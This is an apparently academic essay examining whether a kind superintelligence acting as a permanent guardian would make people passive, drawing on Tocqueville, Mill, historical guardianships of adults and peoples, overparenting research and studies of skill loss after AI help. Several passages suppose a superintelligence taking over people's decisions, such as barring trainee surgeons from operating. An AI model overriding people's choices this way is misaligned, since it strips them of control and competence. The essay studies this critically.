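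### Guardians chosen by vote

When Tocqueville complains of perpetual childhood, he is objecting to authority that never ends. He considers whether electing the guardians would help. He thinks people want both to be led and to be free, and try to satisfy both wishes by voting for the power that directs them. They leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it.

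Tocqueville concedes that an elected guardian is much better than one who answers to nobody, because people who obey it can at least imagine that they are obeying themselves. But he thinks freedom would matter less in great affairs than in small ones, if people could be sure of having either without the other. Great commands are rare and affect few people, while small ones come daily and gradually wear down the will. He finds it absurd that governments make people "more than kings, and less than men" by trusting them to choose the country's rulers while judging them incapable of managing minor local business.

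A town might vote every four years on whether to keep a superintelligence that plans its meals, timetables, lessons and repairs. This would meet Amodei's demand that AI stay under democratic control, but Tocqueville would still object that being directed in small matters every day makes people servile. A more capable superintelligence wouldn't remove his objection, because good instructions interrupt people as often as bad ones do. But Tocqueville may exaggerate, since people follow a satnav every day without becoming servile, perhaps because they can switch it off and nobody minds.

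He suggests local bodies of private citizens, strong associations, a free press, and courts that must hear even the humblest complaint. All of them give people some power that the central government can't easily take back. These remedies would work against a ruler that can defeat any human attempt to limit it only as long as it chose to respect them, but they could still give people daily practice in managing something.

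### The superhuman despot

People in Mill's Britain often said that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill first objects that such a despot would need detailed knowledge of every branch of administration in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day to supervise it all. He then grants that someone could manage this, and describes the result as a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" governing "a mentally passive people". The description fits a superintelligence quite well, though Mill meant it to sound impossible.

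Mill thinks most people would know no more about public affairs than someone who has never handled a tool knows about a trade. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a subject when the thinking will change nothing, or trains for a post that is closed to them. People would use some practical intelligence in their own households, and a few scholars would study for pleasure. Mill thinks their sympathies would shrink as well, because feeling depends on action, and people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.

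An eighteen-year-old in the town who is thinking of becoming a surgeon faces this problem even if the medical school is open and free. She would spend ten years learning to do something the superintelligence will never need her to do. She might study anatomy as other people study Latin, but the town will still run out of surgeons, even though no one has forbidden her to become one.

Mill says that, in a fairly advanced country, a good despot does more harm than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has his own pleasures, but a good one insists on showing them how to do their own business better. Mill's example is Colbert, the French minister whose regulations fixed the methods that the main industries had to use. He also thinks that two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. A superintelligence may never have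 a Tiberius for a successor, but if it went wrong after fifty good years, the residents would be badly placed to notice or to manage without it.

Unlike most objections to a ruler, Mill's gets stronger as the ruler improves, because the better a superintelligence runs a town, the less reason anybody there has to think about how to run it.

Some of Mill's other arguments are weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. He says that each person is the only safe guardian of their own interests, citing a well-meaning Parliament that never looked at a strike as a working man would. A superintelligence could talk to every striker for hours and might understand them better than any member of Parliament did. Mill also says that free peoples prosper more, comparing the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and England, Holland and Switzerland with Austria. These places differed in trade and geography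 as well as freedom, so the comparison was never strong evidence, and it matters even less if a machine produces the wealth.

Mill's remaining argument is that the main part of good government is improving the people themselves. Someone who cares only about health and comfort can reject this and accept a passive population, provided the machine keeps working. Anyone who cares about people's improvement can object even to a superior ruler, at least if Mill is right that such rule makes people passive. He offers little evidence for this besides history.

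The superintelligence might try to avoid those effects by allowing a free press and elected councils while keeping its power in reserve. Mill considers a despot who does this. Public opinion then forms, and eventually the majority opposes him. Mill thinks he must either give way, which makes him a constitutional king, or enter a conflict that ends with his submission or removal. That prediction wouldn't hold for a superintelligence too strong to remove. The majority might lose repeatedly until people stopped forming opinions. Even if the superintelligence always gave way, people would still hold their freedom "on sufferance", which is close to what Sparrow objects to in a kind master.

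Mill thinks the best excuse for a despot is that he educates his subjects. He believes that any real education eventually makes people want to control their own actions, and remarks that even the Jesuits taught the men who later led French philosophy in the eighteenth century. If he is right, a guardian that teaches honestly should expect the town to ask for its hospital back. If nobody ever asks, the teaching may have been at fault, but this would be weak evidence, because well-educated people also leave many things to experts without regretting it.

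### Peoples that Mill thought immature

Mill makes a large exception to all this. He exempts children from his principle of liberty, and in the chapter before the one on the good despot he treats whole peoples similarly. He says that "savages" must first learn to obey, and so need a nearly or fully despotic government. He thinks a people just out of slavery needs a "parental despotism", which has the force to compel obedience but seldom uses it, and which leaves individuals to do much for themselves. Mill calls this the government of leading-strings, after the cords that held up toddlers as they learned to walk, and thinks the Incas and the Jesuits in Paraguay practised it. He also says that slavery may speed up progress in a very early society. His rankings of peoples are crude and often racist, and European empires relied on similar ones.

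A defender of superintelligent guardianship needs this precedent because it treats adults as wards on the grounds that their society is immature. Mill also expects further stages of progress that are "at present out of sight". A superintelligence might be able to see them, and might judge every existing society to be at an early stage. Mill could hardly object that the members of these societies are adults, because he had already decided that adulthood didn't rule out guardianship in Peru.

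Mill could object to a guardianship that never ended, however far the ruler stood above the people. He allows leading-strings only as "a means of gradually training the people to walk alone". He condemns any government that carries a people through one stage and leaves them unfit for the next, and he thinks the "paternal despotism of China" did so. He judges temporary dictators by the same standard, and excuses one only if, like Solon in Athens, he uses all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

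But Mill sets no date for the end of the training and names nobody to decide when it is complete. A ruler who also controls the schools can keep reporting, truthfully, that the people aren't ready. Mill never visited China or Peru, and the peoples he ranked had no way to dispute their ranking. A superintelligence would know its wards far better than Mill knew those peoples, so its verdict would be better informed, but its wards would have no more chance to contest it.

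## Adults kept as wards in law and empire

Mill wanted despots to train their subjects for freedom, but he set no date for the end of the training. Many real guardianships of adults have also had no end date, and some lasted for centuries. Several things can prolong a guardianship even if nobody plans to make it permanent: the guardian decides whether the ward is ready, the ward gets no practice in making decisions, and the standard of readiness shifts.

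### Roman women

After a Roman father died, his son left guardianship at puberty, but his daughter could stay in it for life. Gaius's *Institutes*, a law textbook from the second century AD, gives the traditional explanation that women were "scatterbrained". A woman's guardian didn't run her property, but she needed his approval to make a will, free a slave or sell land in Italy.

Gaius thought the reason given for keeping adult women under guardianship was "specious rather than true". Women of full age were already handling their own business, and magistrates often forced unwilling guardians to approve transactions. The guardianship still lasted about another century and a half, and probably disappeared between 320 and 325, under the emperor Constantine.

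The emperor Augustus, who wanted a higher birth rate, had earlier exempted from guardianship freeborn women who bore three children and former slaves who bore four. This exemption had nothing to do with the official reason for guardianship, which was that women were easily cheated, because bearing children doesn't make anyone harder to cheat. In 263 an Egyptian woman called Aurelia Thaisous wrote to the governor to put her exemption on file. She mentioned her children, as the law required, and added that she could read and write.

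Women's experience in business probably helped make the guardian's approval a formality. Guardians kept their power longest where they had money at stake. A man who freed a slave woman became her guardian. By refusing to let her make a will, he could inherit ahead of her children, until a law of 178 put the children first.

Gaius also mentions that children could call a guardian to account for managing their affairs badly, but only once they had grown up. A ward whose guardian manages their affairs and who never comes of age would never get that chance.

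### Native American nations

In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on Cherokee land. The Cherokees already had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. Chief Justice John Marshall nevertheless wrote in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* that the tribes were "domestic dependent nations" in a "state of pupilage". He said their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian".

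This description helped to decide the case. The Cherokees could sue Georgia directly in the Supreme Court only if they were a foreign state, and Marshall concluded that they weren't. Georgia had made it a crime for them to govern themselves in their own country, but the Court said that it "cannot interpose", at least in a case of that form (text on Justia). A year later, in a case brought by the missionary Samuel Worcester, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government, the Cherokees' supposed guardian, still drove most of them west in 1838, and thousands died.

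In *United States v. Kagama* (1886) the Court again called the tribes wards. It based Congress's power over them partly on their "weakness and helplessness", which it admitted the government's own dealings with them had largely caused.

Congress did try setting a date in an 1887 act, which divided much tribal land into individual plots that the government would hold in trust for 25 years. From 1906 officials could end a trust early if they judged the owner "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". Many of the people they released soon lost their land to buyers or for unpaid taxes, so a guardian that judges readiness can also release people too early, especially when those close to it want the land. In 1934 Congress extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, which protected the land but also showed that Congress could drop the 25-year limit when it chose.

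### Mandates and trusteeships

After the First World War the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". The League set up fourteen of these territories, called mandates, counting Syria and Lebanon as one and Palestine and Transjordan as another.

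Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant set different terms for different peoples. Former Ottoman communities would receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". For central Africa, it listed the ruling country's duties without mentioning independence. South West Africa and some Pacific islands could be governed as "integral portions" of the ruling country's territory. Every ruling country had to report to the League each year, and the permanent commission that examined the reports relied heavily on these countries' own accounts. Inhabitants who wanted to complain to the League had to send their petitions through the government that ruled them.

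Iraq became independent in 1932, and the League of Nations' *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) recalled the League's part in this with some pride. Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan were independent by 1946, and Britain gave up Palestine in 1948 during a war. Ten of the other eleven mandates became United Nations trust territories, along with Somaliland, a former Italian colony.

The UN was a stricter supervisor. According to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, the UN Charter made progress towards self-government or independence a basic aim for every trust territory. A Trusteeship Council could examine petitions and send missions to visit the territories. All eleven territories became independent or joined a neighbouring country, eight of them between 1957 and 1962. Nauru followed in 1968 and New Guinea in 1975. Palau, the last remaining part of the Pacific Islands territory,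 voted on its future in 1993 and became independent in 1994.

Somaliland was the only trust territory with a fixed date for independence. Italy had ten years from 1950 to prepare it, and independence came slightly early, in July 1960. Elected governments ran the country for nine years before the army seized power. Nobody knows whether another decade under Italy would have helped, though critics could say that the Somalis needed longer.

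In December 1960 the UN General Assembly dropped readiness as a condition for independence, declaring that a lack of preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Many of the countries that voted for this had recently been colonies.

The remaining mandate, South West Africa, shows how little a reviewer can do without the power to enforce its decisions. South Africa refused to make the territory a trusteeship. The General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa had to leave. South Africa stayed until 1990, when the territory became independent as Namibia after a long guerrilla war.

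It is hard to tell how much UN supervision mattered, even where it seemed to work. The United Nations' *Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories (1945-1999)* lists both Nigeria, an ordinary colony, and French Togoland, a trust territory. Both became independent in 1960. Independence movements and the weakness of the European powers probably mattered more than the annual reports.

### Leaving guardianship today

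Courts still appoint guardians for adults, many of whom resemble the people Locke thought would need care all their lives. *Improving Virginia's Adult Guardian and Conservator System* (2021), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), counted about 12,000 adults under guardianship in Virginia. Between October 2018 and March 2021, courts restored the rights of about 30 of them, or one in 400.

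Most of the wards had conditions, such as dementia, that were unlikely to improve, so this figure doesn't show that Virginia was keeping hundreds of capable people under guardianship. But nearly half were under 45, and state law required no periodic review, so a person could recover without any court noticing. Wood and Pogach (2018), in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, agree that restoration is rare across the United States, but say the data are too poor to show how rare.

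In Virginia the ward, the guardian or anyone else acting for the ward may ask the court to restore the ward's rights, but asking can be difficult. KFF Health News' *A Catch-22 Trips Up Some in Legal Guardianship* describes Clouse, a man whose brain injury had improved enough for him to work as a welder and marry, with his parents' permission. He needed a lawyer to end the guardianship, but his parents controlled his money and would have had to approve hiring one. He eventually found a lawyer who worked for free. Only twelve states guarantee a court-appointed lawyer to people in his position, according to Wood and Pogach.

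The burden of proof also varies. According to the National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship*, eight states require "clear and convincing" evidence that the ward should get their rights back, and seven require only that this be more likely than not. In two states, once the ward has made an initial case, anyone who objects must prove that the guardianship is still needed. The statutes of 34 jurisdictions set no standard. So two people with the same abilities and evidence could get different results depending on where they live.

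Guardians also influence whether petitions succeed. The National Council on Disability cites a study in which half of the petitions succeeded when the guardian supported them, but a third did when the guardian objected. Some courts have let guardians charge the ward for opposing the ward's petition. In North Carolina, however, about three-quarters of 223 petitions between 2010 and 2015 succeeded. Getting to court may therefore be harder than winning there, although the people who manage to petition probably have the strongest cases.

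The court is supposed to determine whether a person can make decisions, but the standard can also shift during the assessment to whether she needs help. Pollock and Rusciano point out in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases* that evaluators may be asked whether someone can manage daily tasks, and that a "no" counts in favour of guardianship. But a woman who needs help getting dressed may be perfectly able to decide where to live.

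### Support instead of a guardian

Supported decision-making is meant to keep those two questions apart. The person keeps the right to decide and chooses people to help. The American Bar Association describes supporters who gather information, explain the risks, and pass the decision on to a bank or doctor. In Indiana, a court ended the guardianship of Jamie Beck, aged 27, after she showed she could manage with this kind of help. Thirty-nine US states now recognise supported decision-making agreements in law, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*. Even so, *Wyoming Is Haunted by Ghost Guardianships* (2025) reports that guardianship is becoming more common in the US.

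Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" and that governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the treaty went further and said that support should replace guardianship entirely. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee thinks others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests.

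Critics reply that support alone isn't enough for some people. A man in a coma has made no decision for his supporters to carry out, and a woman with advanced dementia may give no sign of what she prefers. Someone else then decides, and calling that person a supporter may make them harder to hold responsible.

Ireland's experience gives the critics some support. In April 2023 it began to replace adult wardship, which rested on an 1871 law, and gave itself three years to release all 2,173 adult wards. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) reports that courts had discharged 250 people by the end of November 2025. Of these, 33 needed no formal support, 22 needed a co-decision-maker to make decisions jointly with them, and 195 got a representative to make decisions for them. Unlike the old guardians, representatives must follow the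 person's own wishes as far as practicable.

Some of the 195 could make decisions with help. Researchers watched 66 hearings, and in five cases the court appointed a representative because no suitable co-decision-maker was available. A superintelligence could patiently help everyone who needed it, so a shortage of helpers would be a poor reason to make it a guardian.

Ireland failed to discharge many of its wards by the deadline of 26 April 2026. About 1,400 were still waiting on 17 March, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Capacity for change* (2026). A new Act kept the deadline, but courts can now extend it in individual cases until October 2027 at the latest, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). Between April 2023 and November 2025, 210 wards died, nearly as many as the courts discharged.

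Much of the resistance came from people who seem to have meant well. David Barniville, president of the High Court, opposed forcing people out of wardship, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *1,469 wards of court remain despite looming deadline* (2025). A group representing wards' families told RTÉ (2024) that the new system was grossly unfair. Many relatives worried about who would look after the money.

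Some wards were frightened too. They told the National Disability Authority's researchers that they had missed the chance other people get to learn by making decisions, and several doubted that they could decide well. Wards who had already left said they felt free but also anxious about their new responsibility. Wardship had left people unprepared for release, so staying seemed safer.

### Why some wardships ended

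| Wards | End date | Outside reviewer | Pressure from wards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman women | None | Magistrates, for single transactions | Little on record | Ended by about 325 |
| Native Americans with land in trust | 25 years | Courts that deferred to Congress | Strong | Congress extended the trusts indefinitely |
| Somaliland | Ten years | UN Trusteeship Council | Strong | Ended on time in 1960 |
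| South West Africa | None | UN and International Court of Justice | Strong, including armed revolt | Ended in 1990 |
| Irish adult wards | April 2026 | High Court | Few applications | Extensions possible until October 2027 |

A fixed date seems to work best when the guardian can't change it. Italy had no power to give itself another ten years in Somaliland, whereas Congress could extend its own trusts. Even a date that gets postponed can be useful. Few Irish wards had applied to leave, but in October 2025, with the deadline six months away, Barniville listed all the remaining cases so that the process would start without the wards having to apply.

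The effect of pressure from wards is harder to judge. The Cherokees argued their case well but still lost their land, because the United States could ignore them without serious consequences. Colonies with large populations could make themselves expensive to govern. There is little evidence that Roman women campaigned against guardianship, but they kept doing business until their guardians had hardly anything to do. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the cases are few and differ in almost every other way.

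### If the guardian is kind and competent

Many of these guardians wanted something from their wards, such as an inheritance or land. Others were wrong about them, like the lawyers who once thought women scatterbrained. A superintelligence is assumed to have neither fault, so a defender of the parental reply can fairly say that history shows only what bad guardians do. But some of what kept these wardships going didn't depend on bad guardians.

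A benevolent superintelligence would judge readiness more honestly than the officials who assessed Native American landowners. It would truthfully report any improvement by the town's doctors, but if it cares about every patient who still dies, it may sincerely keep judging the doctors unready. The Irish families are probably the closest human comparison, because most of them wanted to protect someone they loved and many preferred to wait.

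The standard could also rise without cheating. The test in Article 22 was whether peoples could cope with the "strenuous conditions of the modern world", which the ruling countries had done much to create. A superintelligence wouldn't invent requirements to keep the hospital, but its new treatments could still raise the standard unless it judged the doctors only on treatments they could manage.

The lack of practice is the hardest of these problems for a kind guardian to avoid. Surgeons who are still learning lose more patients than the superintelligence would, so it has a good reason to stop the town's surgeons from operating each time they could practice. Roman women got their practice partly because their guardians didn't care enough to stop them.

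## What research on overparenting shows, and what it says about superintelligent care

A superintelligence that keeps trainee surgeons away from patients, for the patients' sake, does what many loving parents do on a smaller scale. A father who ties his daughter's shoelaces every morning gets her to school on time, but she doesn't learn to tie them. Psychologists call help, protection or control beyond what suits a child's age overparenting, or helicopter parenting. Mill predicted that a good despot would make people passive, but he had little evidence besides history. Research on overparenting comes closer to testing his prediction and supports part of it, though more weakly than newspaper stories about helicopter parents suggest.

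### What counts as overparenting

The phrase "helicopter parenting" comes from a 1990 handbook for parents, which predicted that children whose parents always rescued them would leave home and spend eighteen months "flunking out of college or meandering about". Journalists took up the idea, and several teams of psychologists wrote questionnaires based partly on the press stories. *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood* (Howard, Bota and Lamb, 2026) counts at least 16 questionnaires and finds no agreed definition.

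The questionnaire designers all had at least one of three things in mind: involvement that limits a grown child's autonomy, stepping in to solve the child's problems, and doing what the child should be able to do alone. A question about parents who intervene with their child's professors clearly fits, but many of the questions are about other things, such as help with transport. One questionnaire has a group of questions about parents who discuss their children's interests and give advice. A student with attentive parents could get a fairly high score even if they had never overruled her.

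Howard and colleagues gave 1,222 people aged 18 to 25 a description of helicopter parenting and asked how well items from existing questionnaires matched it. The ratings varied widely. For nearly half of the 54 items, people thought the behaviour counted only if it happened often. They were more likely to call a behaviour helicopter parenting if they thought parents did it to control their children or because they feared the children would fail. For twelve items, people whose own parents had behaved that way rated the behaviour as a poorer match than other people did. They may have understood their parents' reasons better, or just been used to the behaviour. It would be hard to tell these explanations apart in a survey of people who had grown up under a superintelligence, too.

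The definitions also depend on what a child should be able to do at a certain age. There is a rough standard for nineteen-year-olds, because most of them write their own emails to professors, but there is none for adults who live with a superintelligence. Taking the hospital away from the town's doctors is overparenting if they should be as good as other human doctors, but if they should be as good as the superintelligence, hardly any amount of help would be too much. Research on overparenting can't settle which standard is right, so it doesn't help resolve the dispute between the sufficient and comparative views.

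### How strong the link is

*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 53 studies. Young adults with helicopter parents had more internalising problems, such as anxiety and low mood. They also did worse on academic adjustment, self-regulation and self-efficacy (the belief that they can manage things). The 111 effects were small to moderate.

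Two other meta-analyses give more exact figures for mental health. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, combined 52 studies of 20,357 people, most of them around twenty years old. Overparenting had a correlation of 0.15 with depression, 0.14 with anxiety, and 0.19 with a mixed group of symptoms that included stress and worry. *Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring* (2025) covers 44 studies of 21,607 people, including some published in Chinese. Its correlations were 0.20 for depression and 0.16 for anxiety. The two analyses agree fairly well, though they probably include many of the same studies.

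A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of variation that two things have in common, about 2% for a correlation of 0.15 and 4% for 0.20. Suppose researchers rank 200 young adults by how much their parents overparent, then split them into two halves. If overparenting had nothing to do with depression, each half would contain about 50 of the 100 most depressed people. With a correlation of 0.15, the more overparented half would contain about 55 and the other half about 45. With 0.20, the numbers would be about 56 and 44. Guessing how depressed a student is from how much her parents overparent would therefore be only slightly more accurate than chance.

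Even these figures may be too high. Howard and colleagues point out that only 22% of the separate associations behind the first set of figures differed significantly from zero. Zhang and Ji also found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish striking results but not dull ones. Their evidence is mixed, because publication bias would normally make the link look stronger in published studies, but the unpublished studies of anxiety found a stronger link than the published ones.

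However, an average over such different questionnaires could hide a larger effect of one kind of behaviour. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which only the questions about limiting autonomy consistently predicted trouble managing emotions. Students whose parents liked regular updates on their daily lives had slightly less trouble. If that result is general, a superintelligence might do people little harm by knowing everything about their days, but more by making their decisions.

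### Whether the parents cause the distress

About 92% of the studies that Zhang and Ji collected measured parents and children at a single time, so they can't show whether the overparenting or the child's problems came first. A mother may phone her son every day because he is depressed. Zhang and Ji cite Jian Jiao (2022), who found that young adults' distress predicted later overparenting, so struggling children do seem to prompt more help. *Autonomy and overparenting* (2024) suggests instead that parents may overparent out of their own desires and needs, with little regard for what the child is like.

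A common cause could also explain the link. Depression and anxiety are moderately to highly heritable, and anxious parents may hover more. An anxious mother could then hover and have an anxious daughter, even if the hovering had no effect on the daughter. Studies of twins or adopted children could help separate these explanations, but the questionnaire studies that make up most of this research can't.

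Zhang and Ji found a correlation of 0.18 between overparenting and depression when children described their parents' behaviour, but only 0.01 when parents described it themselves. Parents may be bad at noticing that they interfere, or unhappy children may see ordinary concern as interference. It is also possible that parental help does harm mainly when the child experiences it as intrusive.

The last explanation would be convenient for a superintelligence, which could help people so discreetly that nobody felt managed. If it fixed a surgeon's mistake before she noticed it, she would go home in a good mood without having learned anything from the mistake, and questionnaires about depression wouldn't measure the lost learning.

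### Autonomy, competence and closeness

Most researchers explain the harm with self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), competence (feeling able to get things done) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). A mother who chooses her son's university courses makes his studies feel less his own. He may also think she doubts his ability, and he may feel less close to her because she doesn't trust him. But her involvement could also make him feel loved, so the theory doesn't predict that every effect will be bad.

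Wang, Boele and colleagues (2025), in *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being*, tested this explanation on 350 first-year university students in Hong Kong. Every two weeks for an academic year, the students reported their mothers' behavior, their own mood, and how autonomous, competent and close to others they felt. The analysis compared each student with the same student at other times, so lasting differences between families, including genetic ones, couldn't have produced the results.

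When students reported more helicopter parenting than usual, their mood four weeks later was no worse overall. Their feelings of autonomy and closeness fell slightly after two weeks, but their feelings of competence didn't change significantly. If a mother's helicopter parenting score rose by one point on a five-point scale, her child's sense of autonomy two weeks later fell by about 0.04 points on a six-point scale. The parenting had a barely measurable effect on later bad moods through these drops.

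The results were different within a single fortnight. Students who reported more helicopter parenting than usual also reported more of both good and bad feelings, and felt closer to others. Perhaps their mothers were both comforting and annoying, or stepped in during eventful weeks. In an exploratory analysis, mothers' reports of helicopter parenting predicted worse moods later, which doesn't fit well with Zhang and Ji's finding that parents' reports hardly matter.

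The study is better evidence about cause than a single survey, but it lasted only a few weeks. Tocqueville worried that years of small instructions would gradually wear down the will. Nobody has followed families for long enough, with measurements this careful, to test that. The students were also all living at home because of the pandemic, so they may have had less opportunity than usual to get away from their mothers.

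Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, treat supporting a child's autonomy and controlling the child as two separate processes. A superintelligence that never nagged, threatened or made anyone feel guilty might therefore score very low on control and still do nothing to support autonomy. If it politely did everything for the residents of a town, they would have nobody to rebel against, but they would also have no decisions to make.

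### Families that expect involvement

Much of this research comes from the United States, where parents generally expect their grown children to become independent. Parents in some other countries expect to stay more involved, and their children may see this as ordinary affection.

The evidence on cultural differences is mixed. Zhang and Ji found that overparenting was about as strongly linked to depression and anxiety in collectivist cultures as in individualist ones. *Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring* also found no cultural difference for those outcomes, but it did find one for life satisfaction. In non-Western samples, more overparenting was linked to slightly higher satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.15. In Western samples, it was either unrelated to satisfaction or linked to lower satisfaction.

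Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Can helicopter parenting be beneficial for parent–child relationships?*, surveyed 441 American and 217 Korean students. They expected students whose parents hovered a lot to have worse relationships with them. In both countries, these students instead reported better relationships than students whose parents hovered little. The survey took place at one time, so it can't show whether the hovering improved the relationships. Close families may simply be more involved in each other's lives.

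A defender of the parental reply can fairly cite these results, which suggest that people can live with a great deal of interference and still feel loved, especially if they grew up expecting it, as residents born under a superintelligence would have. But the survey measured closeness, for instance by asking students how close they felt to their mothers. A student can feel very close to a mother who makes all the important decisions for her and still be unable to make one herself.

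### When an adult takes over

Experiments avoid the question of which came first, because the researchers choose who gets help. In 2021 the psychologist Julia Leonard and colleagues ran two such experiments with 150 American children aged four and five. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) describes how an adult remarked that the task was hard and offered to "just do it for you". Children who had received this unrequested help gave up sooner on a later task.

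Sierksma and Brummelman ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 619 children aged seven to nine. In the first, at a science museum in Amsterdam, children solved six puzzles on a laptop. The computer told every child that three answers were right and three were wrong, regardless of how they had actually done. It then told them that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided what help they needed. In fact, each child was randomly assigned to get the correct answer to the seventh puzzle, a hint, or no help.

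Across the three experiments, children who got the answer rated their ability at the puzzles about 0.3 points lower, on a six-point scale, than children who got no help. A hint lowered the ratings by almost as much. Both kinds of help also raised children's ratings of how much help they needed, by 0.7 to 0.8 points. About a quarter of those who got the answer later misreported the help they had received, and most of these said they had received none. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that the children were ashamed, though they didn't measure shame.

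The findings weren't all consistent. The second experiment, held over video calls during the pandemic, mostly found no effects. In the third, children who had received help chose easier tasks afterwards but persisted with a task for about as long as the others, unlike the younger children in Leonard's experiments. Sierksma and Brummelman suggest that the experimenter's absence may explain this, since a child with no adult in the room has no reason to expect one to take over.

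If they are right, the children in Leonard's experiments may have sensibly guessed that the adult who had solved the last puzzle would solve the next one too, rather than lost confidence or willpower. Mill's citizens reason similarly when they don't train for posts that are closed to them. A superintelligence would always be present, and its wards would be right to expect it to step in.

The Dutch experiments also separate two harms that usually occur together, the loss of practice and the message that somebody has judged the child to need help. The help lasted for one puzzle, so the children missed almost no practice, and the message must have lowered their opinion of themselves. In the first experiment they still thought they could learn new things from the puzzles, so the message seems to have been about their present ability, not their potential.

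Wang, Shachnai and Leonard report in *Hidden costs of overparenting* that children aged six to eight feel worse about their own abilities when adults take over for other children. They attribute this to children crediting a classmate's success to ability and overlooking the parent who did the work. Similarly, if a town boasted about its hospital and nobody mentioned that a superintelligence ran it, doctors in a neighbouring town might conclude that they were unusually bad at medicine.

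### Why parents take over

Parents who want capable children still take over tasks such as fastening a child's coat. Leonard and Shachnai attribute this to parents underestimating what children can do and undervaluing what they would learn by trying. They add that parents take over practical tasks more often than academic ones.

The second mistake seems fairly easy to correct. In *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds. The parents said they took over less on tasks they thought would teach their child something, and they mostly thought this of academic tasks. In two further studies, with 140 participants in all, parents took over less when the researchers described getting dressed as a chance to learn.

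Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, model the parent's choice as planning under uncertainty. The parent can't see the child's ability directly and has to estimate it before deciding whether to step in. A much simpler calculation, which leaves the uncertainty out, is enough to show how a permanent guardian differs from a parent. Let *L* be the cost of letting the ward try today, *V* the benefit of today's practice on each later occasion when the ward does the task alone, and *n* the number of those occasions. If practice has no value apart from its later use, the guardian should let the ward try only when

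*n* × *V* > *L*.

Suppose letting a four-year-old dress herself takes 10 extra minutes this morning, and the practice saves her parents half a minute on each of the next 100 mornings when she dresses alone. They lose 10 minutes and gain 50, so they should let her try. But if they planned to dress her for the rest of her life, *n*, the number of mornings she later dresses alone, would be zero, and the practice would save them no time. They would then be right to dress her every morning, even if they judged her ability accurately.

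A superintelligence wouldn't make either of the mistakes that Leonard and Shachnai describe. It would know how good each trainee surgeon was and how much an operation would teach her. If it intended to run the hospital permanently, though, *n* would be zero, and it would let her operate only when that added no risk. If it planned to leave in thirty years, *n* would be thousands of operations, and it would have a reason to accept some risk now. So whether a guardian plans to leave affects what it does every day, long before it leaves. Tocqueville objects separately to a guardian's aims and to its effects, but a guardian with the wrong aim is much more likely to have the bad effects.

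The guardian could avoid this result by valuing competence for its own sake. It would then let people practise surgery even though they would never need the skill, much as parents pay for piano lessons without expecting a concert career. But unlike piano practice, practising surgery can kill people, and a guardian that cared about its patients would need to value the surgeons' skill very highly to accept those deaths.

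### When people lose AI help

The children in overparenting studies have helpers with only human abilities. A few recent studies have looked at people who worked with AI and then had to work without it. Their position is closer to that of a town that gets its hospital back.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one of the clearest studies, a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During maths practice, some students could use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some could use a tutoring version that gave hints its designers had prepared with teachers, and some had only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their books, while those who had used the tutoring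 version did about as well as the books-only group.

The students who used the ordinary chatbot presumably asked it for answers and copied them down, so the harm came mostly from lost practice, and it took only a few lessons. The tutoring version avoided most of the harm, but the 127% improvement during practice brought no benefit on the exam. Similarly, people who look at how well a town does with a superintelligence's help will learn very little about how it would do alone.

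Experienced professionals may also lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a difference in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI was the cause, these doctors lost some of their skill within months, even though they were still doing the work and kept their authority.

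There isn't yet much good evidence of this kind. Students probably learn more from AI that explains things or gives them practice than from AI that does the work for them, but a few lessons at one school can't show how far that holds.

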